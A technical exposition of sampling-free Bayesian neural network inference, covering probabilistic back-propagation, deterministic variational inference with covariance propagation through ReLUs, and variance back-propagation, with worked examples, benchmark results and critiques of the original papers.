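DVI belongs to a family of methods that push means and variances through a network, several of which *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) lists. The closest forerunner is probabilistic back-propagation, or PBP. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave every weight an independent Gaussian and passed means and variances forward, treating the units within a layer as independent of one another. The mean and variance of the output, with the noise variance added, give a Gaussian for the target, and so a probability density Z for the value actually observed. PBP then updates the mean m and variance v of each weight:

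$$m^{\text{new}}=m+v\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial m},\qquad v^{\text{new}}=v-v^2\left[\Big(\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial m}\Big)^2-2\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial v}\right].$$

If Z is correct, these rules produce the Gaussian whose mean and variance match those of the exact posterior after one more observation. In the one-weight example, the prior had mean 0 and variance 1, and the first measurement was 1.2 at x = 1, so the predictive variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The derivative of log Z with respect to the mean is 1.2/1.25 = 0.96. The update gives a mean of 0.96 and a variance of 0.2, as does Bayes' rule.

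PBP has no ELBO and no learning rate, but it handles one data point at a time and needs several passes over the data. Each pass counts every point again, so in the one-weight example a second pass would lower the variance from 1/57 to 1/113. Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledge that too many passes can make the variances too small.

"Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks" compares its method, PBP, with ordinary training and with Graves's sampling method on ten regression datasets. PBP had the lowest error on six. Its test log-likelihood was higher than the sampling method's on eight datasets and practically tied on the other two. On the Boston housing data, PBP took 13 seconds, against 677 for ordinary training and 1,035 for sampling, largely because the other two methods needed 30 trial runs to choose their settings.

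DVI keeps the forward pass of means and variances but adds the covariances between units. It also replaces the point-by-point updates with ordinary gradient steps on the ELBO, so it can train on batches.

### The weighted sums

Take a layer whose inputs h_i are the ReLU outputs of the layer before. In variational dropout these inputs are plain numbers by the time the layer uses them, because the method has already drawn the earlier layers' noise. In DVI they are still random. As before, the weight from input i to unit j has mean μ_ij and variance σ_ij², and b_j is the unit's pre-activation. Leaving out biases, which only add their own means and variances, the rules are

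$$\mathbb E[b_j]=\sum_i \mathbb E[h_i]\,\mu_{ij},$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(b_j,b_k)=\sum_{i,l}\mu_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_l)\,\mu_{lk}\;+\;\mathbb 1[j=k]\sum_i\mathbb E[h_i^2]\,\sigma_{ij}^2 .$$

The double sum carries forward uncertainty from earlier layers. The last term adds the uncertainty from this layer's weights, and the indicator 𝟙[j = k] restricts it to the variance of each unit, because different units have independent weights. If the inputs are fixed numbers, the double sum is zero, leaving the mean and variance that local reparameterisation uses.

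Both rules are exact under a mean-field posterior. DVI then makes an approximation by treating the pre-activations b as jointly Gaussian. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) points out a source of error here for Bayesian networks, which is that a random weight times a random input is not Gaussian. But a pre-activation is the sum of many such products, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. The terms here are not quite independent, because units that share inputs vary together, and training could strengthen the dependence. Wu and colleagues therefore rely partly on the theorem and partly on checking the approximation.

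### Through the ReLU

For a Gaussian pre-activation with mean γ and variance δ, let r = γ/√δ be the mean measured in standard deviations. Let φ be the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution, so that Φ(r) is the probability that the ReLU is on. The output h = max(0, b) then has

$$\mathbb E[h]=\sqrt{\delta}\;S(r),\quad S(r)=\varphi(r)+r\,\Phi(r),\qquad \mathbb E[h^2]=\delta\big[r\varphi(r)+(1+r^2)\Phi(r)\big].$$

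These formulas are exact. A pre-activation with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. S is a smoothed ReLU, close to zero when r is very negative and close to r when r is large.

The covariance between two units also requires the average of their product. No elementary formula exists for that, so Wu and colleagues built one from its behaviour at the extremes. If unit i is far above zero, its ReLU is always on and h_i is simply b_i, which makes the average easy to calculate. If either unit is far below zero, the product vanishes. A single symmetric expression has all of these limits, and a bell-shaped bump makes up the difference in the middle:

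$$\mathbb E[h_ih_k]\approx\sqrt{\delta_i\delta_k}\,\Big\{S(r_i)S(r_k)+\rho\,\Phi(r_i)\Phi(r_k)+e^{-Q}\Big\},$$

$$e^{-Q}=\frac{\rho\,g}{2\pi}\exp\!\left[-\frac{\rho\,(r_i^2+r_k^2)}{2g(1+\bar\rho)}+\frac{\arcsin\rho-\rho}{\rho\,g}\,r_ir_k\right].$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two pre-activations, ρ̄ = √(1 − ρ²) and g = arcsin ρ − ρ/(1 + ρ̄). Wu and colleagues chose the coefficients so that the value and the first and second derivatives are correct at r_i = r_k = 0.

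DVI's approximation can now be checked against an exact formula published since. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, express the average product using the two-dimensional Gaussian cumulative distribution. For two pre-activations with mean 1, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, their formula gives 1.5361. DVI's formula gives the same value to four decimals, but would give 1.5275 without the bump.

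The table of coefficients in Wu and colleagues' DVI paper has a misprint for the ReLU, with a plus sign in g where a minus belongs and no factor ρ in front of the exponential. At r_i = r_k = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the misprinted formula is off by 0.11, while the correct one is exact. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, report a largest error of 0.116 for DVI's formula at this correlation, which the misprint probably explains. Their alternative is an infinite series in powers of ρ, which also works for other nonlinearities. Its first term is the same ρΦ(r_i)Φ(r_k). According to *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), the series needs at least four terms to do better than DVI.

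### What the covariances are for

Suppose the two units just described, with mean 1, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, feed a unit in the next layer through weights that each have variance 0.1. After the ReLU, the two units each have a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 0.75, and their covariance is 0.36.

If both weight means are 1, the next pre-activation has a variance of 2.61. If they are 1 and −1, the two units' shared fluctuations partly cancel, and the variance is 1.16. Diagonal DVI (dDVI) keeps the variances of the activations but drops their covariances, so it gives 1.89 in both cases.

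dDVI can err in either direction, and whether the errors average out depends on the signs of the weights. Like PBP, it assumes that units are independent. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) still makes this assumption, using diagonal covariances.

In a network with a single hidden layer, DVI computes the mean and variance of the output exactly. The inputs are fixed and each hidden unit has its own independent weights under a mean-field posterior, so the hidden units are independent of one another. Every ρ is therefore zero, and so is every covariance between hidden units. Their pre-activations are also exactly Gaussian. With constant noise, the data-fit term depends only on the output's mean and variance, so it is exact too. The approximations begin to matter with a second hidden layer, or when the network predicts its own noise level.

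### The data-fit term when the noise varies

In heteroscedastic regression, let m be the predicted value and ℓ the network's second output, the log of the noise variance. Both are random because the weights are. Angle brackets denote their averages, so ⟨m⟩ is the mean prediction. Σ_mm is the variance of the prediction across weights, Σ_ℓℓ is the variance of ℓ, and Σ_mℓ is the covariance of the two. If the outputs are jointly Gaussian, the expected log-likelihood of a target y is

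$$-\frac{(y-\langle m\rangle+\Sigma_{m\ell})^2+\Sigma_{mm}}{2\nu}-\frac{\langle\ell\rangle+\log 2\pi}{2}.$$

Here ν = exp(⟨ℓ⟩ − Σ_ℓℓ/2) is an effective noise variance. When ℓ is fixed, Σ_ℓℓ and Σ_mℓ are zero, and the expression reduces to the earlier rule of squared error plus variance.

The new terms come from averaging over possible noise levels. An error counts for more under weights that predict little noise, so those weights dominate the average. This makes ν smaller than exp⟨ℓ⟩. It also shifts the effective prediction towards what those weights predict, which is why Σ_mℓ appears next to ⟨m⟩.

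At prediction time, DVI uses a Gaussian with mean ⟨m⟩ and variance

$$\Sigma_{mm}+\exp\!\big(\langle\ell\rangle+\Sigma_{\ell\ell}/2\big).$$

The first term is the epistemic variance, and the exponential is the average noise variance. The sign in front of Σ_ℓℓ/2 is the opposite of the one in the training loss. If ⟨ℓ⟩ = log 0.25 and Σ_ℓℓ = 0.2, training divides the squared error by 0.226, but the predicted noise variance is 0.276. Uncertainty about the noise level therefore increases the penalty on errors in training and widens the predictive distribution.

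The true predictive distribution is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, so it has heavier tails than the single Gaussian that DVI produces. To see how much this matters, Wu and colleagues also averaged over samples of the two outputs. Eight of their nine test scores changed by 0.04 or less, and the ninth, on the yacht dataset, fell from −0.47 to −0.55.

### Classification

A classifier has one output a_k per class, called a logit, and the log-probability of class c is a_c minus the logarithm of the sum of all e^{a_k}. The average of a_c is simply its mean. The average of the log-sum-exp has no closed form, so Wu and colleagues expand it to second order around the mean logits. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second derivatives are simple functions of the class probabilities p_k at the mean logits. With Σ_kl for the covariance of two logits, the result is

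$$\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_k e^{a_k}\Big]\approx\log\sum_k e^{\langle a_k\rangle}+\frac12\Big(\sum_k p_k\Sigma_{kk}-\sum_{k,l}p_kp_l\Sigma_{kl}\Big).$$

For two classes whose logits are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, ignoring the variance gives log 2, or about 0.69. The expansion gives 0.94, and the true value is about 0.90. If the two logits were perfectly correlated, the correction would be zero, as it should be, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A diagonal approximation ignores the correlation, so it would still add the correction.

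A similar expansion approximates the predicted class probabilities, but it is reliable only when the variances are small. If the mean logits correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the logits are independent with variance 1, the expansion gives 0.83 and 0.17, which is a sensible move towards even odds. At variance 10 it gives 0.18 and 0.82, reversing the prediction, which symmetric uncertainty in the logits cannot do. Wu and colleagues mention a less computationally demanding alternative that samples only the logits, after DVI has computed their distribution. Both methods worked well in preliminary experiments, but all their published tests were on regression.

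### A prior variance for each layer

The other term in the ELBO, the divergence from the prior, depends on the variance chosen for the prior. Few people have intuitions about the size of a weight, and Wu and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to this choice, so they set the variance by empirical Bayes.

All n weights of a layer share a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance v. The variance has a prior of its own, an inverse gamma distribution with shape κ and scale τ, which discourages extreme values. Collecting the terms of the objective that involve v gives a quantity to minimise:

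$$\Big(\frac n2+\kappa+1\Big)\log v+\frac1v\Big(\tfrac12\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)+\tau\Big).$$

The minimum is at

$$v^*=\frac{\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)+2\tau}{n+2\kappa+2}.$$

This is close to the average squared size of the layer's weights, but the inverse gamma prior shifts it. Training recomputes it as the weights change. With the values that Wu and colleagues used, κ = 1 and τ = 10, a layer of 650 weights whose average squared size is 0.1 gets a prior variance of 0.13. An output layer of 100 weights with the same average squared size gets 0.29, because the inverse gamma prior has more influence when a layer has fewer weights.

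The approach works only while the prior has few free parameters, and DVI fits one per weight matrix. If every weight had a prior with its own mean and variance, the best prior would equal the approximate posterior. The divergence would then be zero, leaving only the data-fit term, so training would become maximum likelihood. The hierarchical prior of Liu and colleagues comes closer to this case, but some divergence remains because its means stay at zero.

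### The 2019 experiments

Wu and colleagues tested DVI on nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository, ranging from 308 to 45,730 examples. They followed the PBP experimental design, with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the protein data) and 20 random splits into 90 per cent training and 10 per cent test data. They compared DVI with plain weight sampling, which used ten draws per step and the same network, noise model and empirical Bayes prior. To separate the effect of the prior, they also ran both methods with a fixed prior whose variance they had tuned by hand.

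The scores below are average test log-likelihoods for six of the nine datasets, and higher is better. A difference of 0.35 means that, on a typical test point, the higher-scoring model gave the true answer about 1.4 times the probability density that the other model did.

| Dataset | DVI | dDVI | Sampling | DVI, fixed prior | Sampling, fixed prior | DVI, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
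| Naval | 6.29 | 6.22 | 5.94 | 6.32 | 6.00 | 5.84 |
| Yacht | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.68 | −0.49 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| Boston | −2.41 | −2.42 | −2.46 | −2.46 | −2.48 | −2.58 |
| Energy | −1.01 | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.07 | −1.07 | −2.09 |
| Kin8nm | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Power plant | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.82 |

DVI clearly outperforms sampling on naval and yacht. On the other seven datasets, the two are within 0.05 of each other, with sampling slightly ahead on kin8nm. Wu and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the results when they write that DVI "consistently outperforms" sampling.

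With the hand-tuned prior, the deterministic method still leads by 0.32 on naval, so that lead is not due to empirical Bayes. Its lead on yacht shrinks from 0.21 to 0.07, mostly because the sampling method does better there without empirical Bayes. On the wine data, the two methods tie at −0.94 with a fixed prior, and both improve slightly with empirical Bayes. The automatic prior thus adds little to the score of a well-tuned network, but it removes the need to tune the prior by hand.

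Letting the network predict its own noise has a bigger effect than either innovation. On the energy data, switching from constant to variable noise raises DVI's score by 1.08, while switching from sampling to DVI raises it by 0.02. Variable noise also explains most of DVI's lead over PBP, which assumes constant noise, on yacht and energy. DVI beats PBP by more than 1 on both datasets, but with constant noise it scores −1.41 and −2.09, against −1.63 and −2.04 for PBP. On naval, however, DVI leads PBP by about 2 even with constant noise.

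Wu and colleagues were surprised that dDVI performed well. This was inevitable with one hidden layer, because the covariances that dDVI drops are already zero in such a network. The two versions can differ at most in how they treat the covariance between the two outputs. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether covariances matter in deeper networks.

### What the comparison with sampling measures

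DVI and the sampling method optimised the same objective for the same model. Wu and colleagues say that both should reach the same test log-likelihood given unlimited time and samples, or a suitable schedule for lowering the learning rate. Sampling scored lower on the naval dataset because ten draws leave noise in the gradient, and with a constant step size that noise keeps the weights moving around the optimum. The gap comes from how well the training went, so a better training recipe could close it.

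A later replication supports this reading. Wright and colleagues used their own implementation to compare DVI with ten-sample Monte Carlo on the same nine datasets, with the same size of network. DVI was well ahead on yacht, −0.23 against −0.53, and ahead by 0.1 or less on five others. But it was behind on naval, 5.73 against 5.92, and on kin8nm, 1.11 against 1.20. One of these two datasets had given DVI its largest win in the 2019 results. Wright and colleagues attribute the differences from the earlier results to different settings.

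They also trained DVI with their more accurate series for the covariances, and the scores changed by 0.08 on naval and 0.02 on yacht. In a network with one hidden layer, both formulas should give zero covariance between hidden units, so the series' greater accuracy probably didn't cause these changes. Changes of this size are probably due to chance, and a difference of 0.05 between two methods could be too.

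Both studies also sampled without local reparameterisation. When Wu and colleagues measured its effect in a test network, it reached the same gradient variance with about a fifth of the samples, and it could process about ten times as many samples in the same time. They didn't train their own network with it, but took its test scores from published results for another group's implementation. That implementation beat DVI on five datasets and lost on four. Several of the differences were larger than 1, in either direction, which suggests that the two groups trained rather different models.

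The same collection of published scores includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior itself and so doesn't need to assume independent weights. It scored higher than DVI on seven of the nine datasets, for example 7.31 against 6.29 on naval, but far lower on yacht. Although the comparison is loose for the same reason, the results fit the view that a mean-field posterior worsens performance in a way that computing the ELBO better can't fix.

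### Cost

Suppose a layer has d inputs and d units. One sampled pass takes on the order of d² multiplications, and S samples take S times as many. DVI has to multiply a d × d covariance matrix by the weights on both sides, which takes on the order of d³ multiplications. Doubling the width therefore takes about four times as much computation for sampling and eight times as much for DVI. DVI also has to store a covariance matrix for every example in the batch, and at 1,000 units each matrix has a million entries.

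According to Wu and colleagues' rule of thumb, DVI took about as long per layer as sampling with 300 draws on a V100, a graphics processor for data centres. dDVI took about as long as a single draw. The experiments used only ten draws for sampling. With 300, the standard error of the sampling estimates would have been about five and a half times smaller, which might have removed much of DVI's advantage. On these figures, dDVI is a better choice than DVI because it is much faster, still has no sampling noise, and lost almost nothing by ignoring covariances on the small networks tested.

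### Depth and narrow layers

With more than one hidden layer, DVI relies heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Wu and colleagues tested this assumption on a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 500 points of one-dimensional data. At one input, they compared DVI's distributions for m and ℓ with those obtained from 20,000 samples of the weights. The curves agreed closely before and after training, even though training could have made the units more dependent.

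The approximation should be less accurate in deep networks, because each layer starts from the previous layer's errors, and in narrow ones, because the central limit theorem needs many terms. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with five layers. DVI still matched the samples well at 125 and 25 units per layer, but not at 5. A version with 25 units and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also matched. They conclude that the approximation holds at practical widths, because networks with fewer than a few dozen units per layer are hard to train. Their evidence is a visual match at a chosen input on a toy problem, and later tests of the Gaussian assumption are more demanding. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* gives a much lower limit on useful depth, reporting that moment propagation achieves competitive benchmark results only in networks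 of one or two layers.

Some error in the propagated moments may do little harm during training. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* suggests that a flexible enough posterior can compensate, because training adjusts the weights' means and variances until the approximate formulas give the right predictions. The learned variances would then partly correct for the formulas' errors, so running the network with weights sampled from the same posterior could give a different spread of predictions.

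## How does variance back-propagation work?

Variance back-propagation (VBP) computes the mean and variance of a network's output without sampling, as DVI does. DVI treats the pre-activations as Gaussian, whereas Haußmann and colleagues rewrite the network so that it contains only multiplications and additions. The means and variances of products and sums have simple exact formulas if the variables are independent.

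### A ReLU as a product

A ReLU with pre-activation b gives the same result as multiplying b by a gate z that is either on or off:

$$\max(0,b)=b\,z,\qquad z=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A network with two hidden layers has the output w₃ᵀ(z₂ ∘ W₂(z₁ ∘ W₁x)), where z₁ and z₂ are the gate vectors of the first and second hidden layers and ∘ denotes entrywise multiplication. For fixed gates, this is a chain of linear operations.

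The gates depend on the random weights, so they are random too. VBP treats each gate as a separate random variable, with one for every unit and data point. It sets the probability that a gate is on to 1/(1 + e^(−Cb)), where b is the unit's pre-activation and the constant C controls how sharply the gate switches. At C = 10, the gate is on with probability 0.993 for a pre-activation of 0.5 and 0.73 for a pre-activation of 0.1. As C grows, the gate approaches the exact step function, and Haußmann and colleagues consider the approximation already tight at values around 10.

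The approximate posterior q then treats all the weights and gates as independent of one another. This assumption makes the rest of the calculation easy but is also the main source of error.

VBP multiplies the units by random zeros and ones. These gates shut off negative pre-activations, so they do the job of the ReLU and do not regularise the network. They may still look like dropout, and *Bayesian Neural Networks for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Haußmann, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends the VBP paper, describes VBP as a kind of input-dependent dropout on a linear network.

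### V-ReLU-Net, the predecessor

Melih Kandemir, one of VBP's three developers, had already used these gates in the Variational ReLU Network (V-ReLU-Net), which he introduced in *Variational closed-Form deep neural net inference* (2018). He designed it to train without gradients. The algorithm updates the random variables one at a time, setting the distribution of each to its optimum given all the others, and needs no learning rate. Kandemir tested the method where ordinary networks tend to do poorly, such as on small datasets and in active learning, where the model selects which examples someone should label.

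V-ReLU-Net makes every update closed-form by adding Gaussian noise to each unit before and after the ReLU, and by treating the noisy values in different layers as independent in its approximate posterior. According to Haußmann, this leads to poor local optima because layers that are not neighbours get no direct feedback from each other. VBP removes the extra noise, keeps the closed-form update for the gates, and trains the weights by gradient descent on the whole network, so an error at the output affects every layer in the same step.

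### How the gate is set

Variational inference has a standard recipe for the best distribution of a single variable: average the model's log-probability over all the others. For a gate, the log-odds of being on are Cb, which is linear in b. If the pre-activation has mean γ, the average log-odds are Cγ, and q gives the gate the probability

$$\pi=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C\gamma}}$$

of being on. Strictly, the log-odds contain a second term, because opening or closing the gate also changes how well the network fits the target. That term does not grow with C, so Haußmann and colleagues drop it. This also makes the gate independent of the target, so the same formula works for a new input whose target is unknown.

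The variance of the pre-activation does not appear in π. A Gaussian pre-activation with mean 0.1 and variance 1 is positive with probability 0.54, but VBP gives its gate a probability of 0.73 at C = 10, and of 1 as C goes to infinity. This discrepancy arises because VBP averages log-odds, and the average of the log-odds can be far from the log-odds of the average probability.

### The variance recursion

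For two independent random numbers a and c,

$$\mathrm{var}[ac]=\mathbb E[a^2]\,\mathrm{var}[c]+\mathrm{var}[a]\,\mathbb E[c]^2 .$$

VBP uses this identity twice per layer. Let unit i have a pre-activation with mean γ_i and variance δ_i. Its output is h_i = z_i b_i. A gate is 0 or 1, so z_i² = z_i, and

$$\mathbb E[h_i]=\pi_i\gamma_i,\qquad \mathrm{var}[h_i]=\pi_i\,\delta_i+\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,\gamma_i^2 .$$

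Unit j in the next layer multiplies these outputs by weights with means μ_ij and variances σ_ij² and adds them up. Its pre-activation has

$$\gamma_j=\sum_i\mu_{ij}\,\mathbb E[h_i],\qquad \delta_j=\sum_i\Big[(\mu_{ij}^2+\sigma_{ij}^2)\,\mathrm{var}[h_i]+\sigma_{ij}^2\,\mathbb E[h_i]^2\Big].$$

The variance at each layer is therefore a function of the variances at the layer before, back to the input, where the variance is zero. If the inputs contain measurement noise of known variance, the recursion can start from that variance instead.

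The name "variance back-propagation" refers to this recursion and has nothing to do with gradients, although VBP also uses ordinary back-propagation to train the weights. In practice, the computer starts at the input and works forwards. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network with the average weights and gates to get the output mean m.
2. Run through it a second time with the variance formulas, reusing the gates and means, to get the output variance s².
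3. Put m and s² into the data-fit term, subtract the divergence from the prior, and update the weights' means and log-variances by gradient descent.

In regression, Haußmann and colleagues also update the noise variance 1/β after each pass over the data, setting it to the average of (y − m)² + s². Including s² makes sense because a fitted model's errors on its own training data underestimate the noise. In linear regression with p weights, a flat prior and N data points, the squared errors average 1 − p/N of the true noise variance, and s² averages the remaining p/N.

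In classification, VBP uses DVI's expansion of the log-sum-exp without the covariances between logits. The thesis also derives a two-class version that passes the output through Φ, the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For a positive example, the data-fit term should be log Φ(m/√(1 + 1/β)) − βs²/2. The thesis prints +s² instead of −βs²/2. The plus sign would reward uncertain predictions, and the regression formula used in the derivation gives a minus sign.

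VBP's rule for the weighted sum is the same as dDVI's with its terms in a different order, so the two methods differ only in how they handle the ReLU. Like dDVI, VBP ignores the covariances between units. Haußmann justifies this as more efficient, because each layer then passes on two vectors instead of a full matrix, and reports no loss of predictive performance in the experiments.

### A small example

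Take a network with input x = 1, two hidden units and one output. The first-layer weights have means 1 and −0.2, the output weights have means 2 and 3, and every weight has variance 0.1. Let C be so large that each gate is fully open or fully closed.

The first unit's pre-activation has mean 1 and variance 0.1. Its gate is open, so its output has the same mean and variance. The second unit's pre-activation has mean −0.2 and variance 0.1, so its gate is closed and its output is exactly zero. The network's output has mean 2 × 1 = 2 and variance (2² + 0.1) × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1² = 0.51. The second unit contributes nothing to this mean or variance, although its pre-activation has a 26 per cent chance of being positive.

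If the output went through another ReLU and a final weight with mean 1 and variance 0.1, the same step would give a variance of (1² + 0.1) × 0.51 + 0.1 × 2² = 0.96.

### The same rule from a tangent

With very large C, π is 1 for a positive mean and 0 for a negative one, and the term π(1 − π)γ² vanishes. VBP's rule for the ReLU becomes

$$(\gamma,\delta)\;\mapsto\;\begin{cases}(\gamma,\delta) & \text{if }\gamma>0\\ (0,0) & \text{if }\gamma<0.\end{cases}$$

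A unit therefore passes on either all of its variance or none. *Sampling-Free Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Nets* (Kandemir, Haußmann and Hamprecht, 2018), the first version of the VBP paper, uses this limit directly in the recursion.

Linearisation, also called the delta method, gives the same rule by replacing a nonlinear function with its tangent at the mean. For a positive mean, the ReLU's tangent is the line b itself, which preserves the mean and variance, while for a negative mean it is the constant zero. The paper derives the rule using gates, but setting C to infinity in its formulas shows that VBP linearises every ReLU.

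VBP's output mean is therefore the output of the mean network, the ordinary network with every weight at its posterior mean. A finite C only rounds the ReLU slightly, and at C = 10 its output dips to −0.028 just left of zero. A unit's mean output, πγ, still depends only on γ, so the weights' variances cannot shift the prediction at any layer. In regression, VBP thus trains an ordinary network on squared error, with penalties on the output variance and the divergence from the prior.

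VBP does not linearise the products of weights, however. In the small example, linearising in all the weights at once would give a variance of 0.50. VBP's identity also includes the product of two weights' variances, which adds the remaining 0.01.

Because the gate is sharp, the variance jumps where the mean crosses zero. If the second unit's mean in the example rose from just below zero to just above it, the output mean would hardly change, but the output variance would rise by (3² + 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.91, from 0.51 to 1.42. Gradient descent cannot account for this jump, because the gradient on either side does not reflect it. A finite C turns the jump into a steep slope.

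*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) also uses the tangent rule, deliberately, to compute how noise in a network's input affects its output. It proves that, for a ReLU with a Gaussian input, the rule gives the Gaussian closest to the output in total variation distance, if a spike at zero counts as a Gaussian of zero width. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. When the input mean is positive, the rule copies the input distribution, which matches the output above zero and misses only the probability at exactly zero. When the mean is negative, more than half of the output's probability is at exactly zero, so a spike there is closer than any Gaussian with nonzero width.

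This argument for VBP is weaker than it may seem, because total variation measures how much probability is misplaced, but not how far. The data-fit term depends on the mean and variance, and that distance affects both. For a pre-activation with mean just below 0 and variance 1, the tangent rule gives an output mean and variance of zero, but the correct values are about 0.40 and 0.34.

A more practical advantage is that the rule leaves the means of an already trained network unchanged, whereas exact ReLU moments shift them at every layer. Petersen and colleagues report that applying moment matching to such networks leads to poor predictions because of this shift. They also warn that dropping the covariances between units can make the variance decay from layer to layer, which is a risk for VBP's recursion too.

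*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) also uses the tangent at the mean pre-activation, and notes that its quality depends on how widely the pre-activation spreads. *Favour* (2023) lists the variance part of the rule as one of two options. It suggests that blocking units in this way may help regularise a network, but notes that the result differs from the exact Gaussian variance.

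### What independent gates miss

A gate depends on its pre-activation b, whose sign determines whether the gate is on. For a Gaussian b, the exact mean output that DVI uses is the sum of γΦ(γ/√δ) and √δ φ(γ/√δ). The first term is the gate's true probability of being on times the mean of b. The second is the covariance between the gate and b, which is positive because the gate turns on when b rises above zero. VBP treats the gate and b as independent, so it loses the second term. At γ = 0 and δ = 1, that term is the entire mean output of 0.40, so a more accurate gate probability would not help.

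The error is largest when a unit's mean is near zero and shrinks once the mean is several standard deviations from zero. VBP's accuracy therefore depends on how many units have a mean close to zero relative to their standard deviation.

### The term missing from the objective

Because the gates are random variables, the full ELBO contains a third term besides the data-fit term and the weights' divergence from the prior. It measures how far q's gates are from the gates that the model would produce for given weights. Averaged over b, the KL divergence for one gate is

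$$\mathbb E\big[\log(1+e^{Cb})\big]-\log(1+e^{C\gamma}).$$

For large C, log(1 + e^t) is close to max(0, t), and the expression becomes approximately

$$C\,\Big\{\mathbb E[\max(0,b)]-\max(0,\gamma)\Big\}.$$

The first quantity in braces is the exact mean output of the ReLU, and the second is VBP's approximation of it. The missing term is therefore C times the amount by which VBP underestimates the unit's mean output. Keeping this term would steer training away from pre-activations that VBP approximates poorly.

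Haußmann and colleagues drop the term, arguing that it is negligible when the variances are small enough and that the penalty on s² already keeps them small. Whether it is negligible depends on the actual values. The term is largest at γ = 0, where the approximate formula gives 0.40 C√δ. The table compares this approximation with the exact expression for a Gaussian pre-activation.

| C | Standard deviation √δ | Approximate formula | Exact expression |
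|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.99 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The first row matches two plots in Haußmann's thesis, which peak at about 0.4 for the formula and 0.1 for a sampling estimate. These values are for one unit and one data point. Test log-likelihoods in the regression experiments are mostly between −3 and 6 per data point, so a single unit's term matters if it is 3.36 but hardly matters if it is 0.02.

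Training starts near the bottom row. Haußmann and colleagues draw the initial log-variances of the weights from a narrow distribution around −9, which makes each weight's standard deviation about 0.011. The standard deviation of a unit's pre-activation is then 0.04 with 13 inputs of typical size 1, and 0.35 with 1,000 such inputs.

The variances need not stay that small. In the regression tests, the prior pushes each weight's standard deviation up towards 0.32, and only the penalty on s² limits it. That penalty works only when the gate is open. A unit with a closed gate adds nothing to s², even if its mean is only just below zero, so the data point does not limit the unit's variance. For a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the approximate formula still gives 3.7 at C = 10. Other data points that turn the same unit on do restrain its weights, so the penalty may work well enough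 overall. Haußmann also reports that pre-activations tend to become clearly positive or clearly negative during training, which would make the term small.

Without this KL term, the objective is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence, because a KL divergence is never negative and leaving one out can only raise the objective. A larger C does not solve the problem, since it brings the gate closer to a true ReLU but increases the missing term in proportion. In the limit that makes VBP a linearisation, the term is infinite for any pre-activation that could have either sign.

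### Biases, convolutions and other layers

Wu and colleagues wrote that the first version of VBP was limited to linear layers without bias, and the formulas in that version indeed contain no biases. In response, the revised paper states that it omits them only to simplify the notation. Adding a constant input of 1 to each layer turns the bias into one more weight, and its variance enters the recursion like any other. The remark about linear layers is harder to understand, since Kandemir and colleagues already handled ReLUs with the gates.

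A convolution is also a weighted sum, so the mean and variance formulas apply with sums over a sliding window. But the recursion, like local reparameterisation, leaves out the correlations between positions that arise because they share weights.

Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, needs another gate. The larger of a and c is az + c(1 − z), where z is 1 if a exceeds c. VBP again sets the gate by comparing the means, so it outputs the larger mean and the variance that goes with it. If the means are 1.0 and 0.9 and the variances 0.04 and 0.25, VBP outputs a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.04, although the second value would be larger 43 per cent of the time if the two were independent Gaussians. Haußmann and colleagues avoided max-pooling in their experiments because tracking the selected values in both passes takes extra time. Instead, they reduced the image resolution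 with strided convolutions, which move the window by more than one pixel at a time.

The gates work for any piecewise linear activation function. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.1 and a sharp gate, a unit with a negative mean passes on a tenth of its mean and a hundredth of its variance. Smooth functions such as tanh first need a piecewise linear approximation.

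Haußmann and colleagues list three restrictions on VBP: a posterior that treats all weights as independent, ReLU activations (or, by the extension above, other piecewise-linear ones), and no batch normalisation. The first can be relaxed by including covariances in the formulas, but this requires more computation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, which makes the activations depend on one another and breaks the independence that VBP relies on. Haußmann suggests replacing it with Actnorm, which sets each unit's scale and shift from one initial batch and then trains them like other parameters.

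Haußmann also expects skip and residual connections, which most deep networks use, to need only minor changes. But a residual connection adds a block's input to its output, and the two are dependent. Adding only their variances would leave out their covariance, and a deep residual network would repeat this error at every block.

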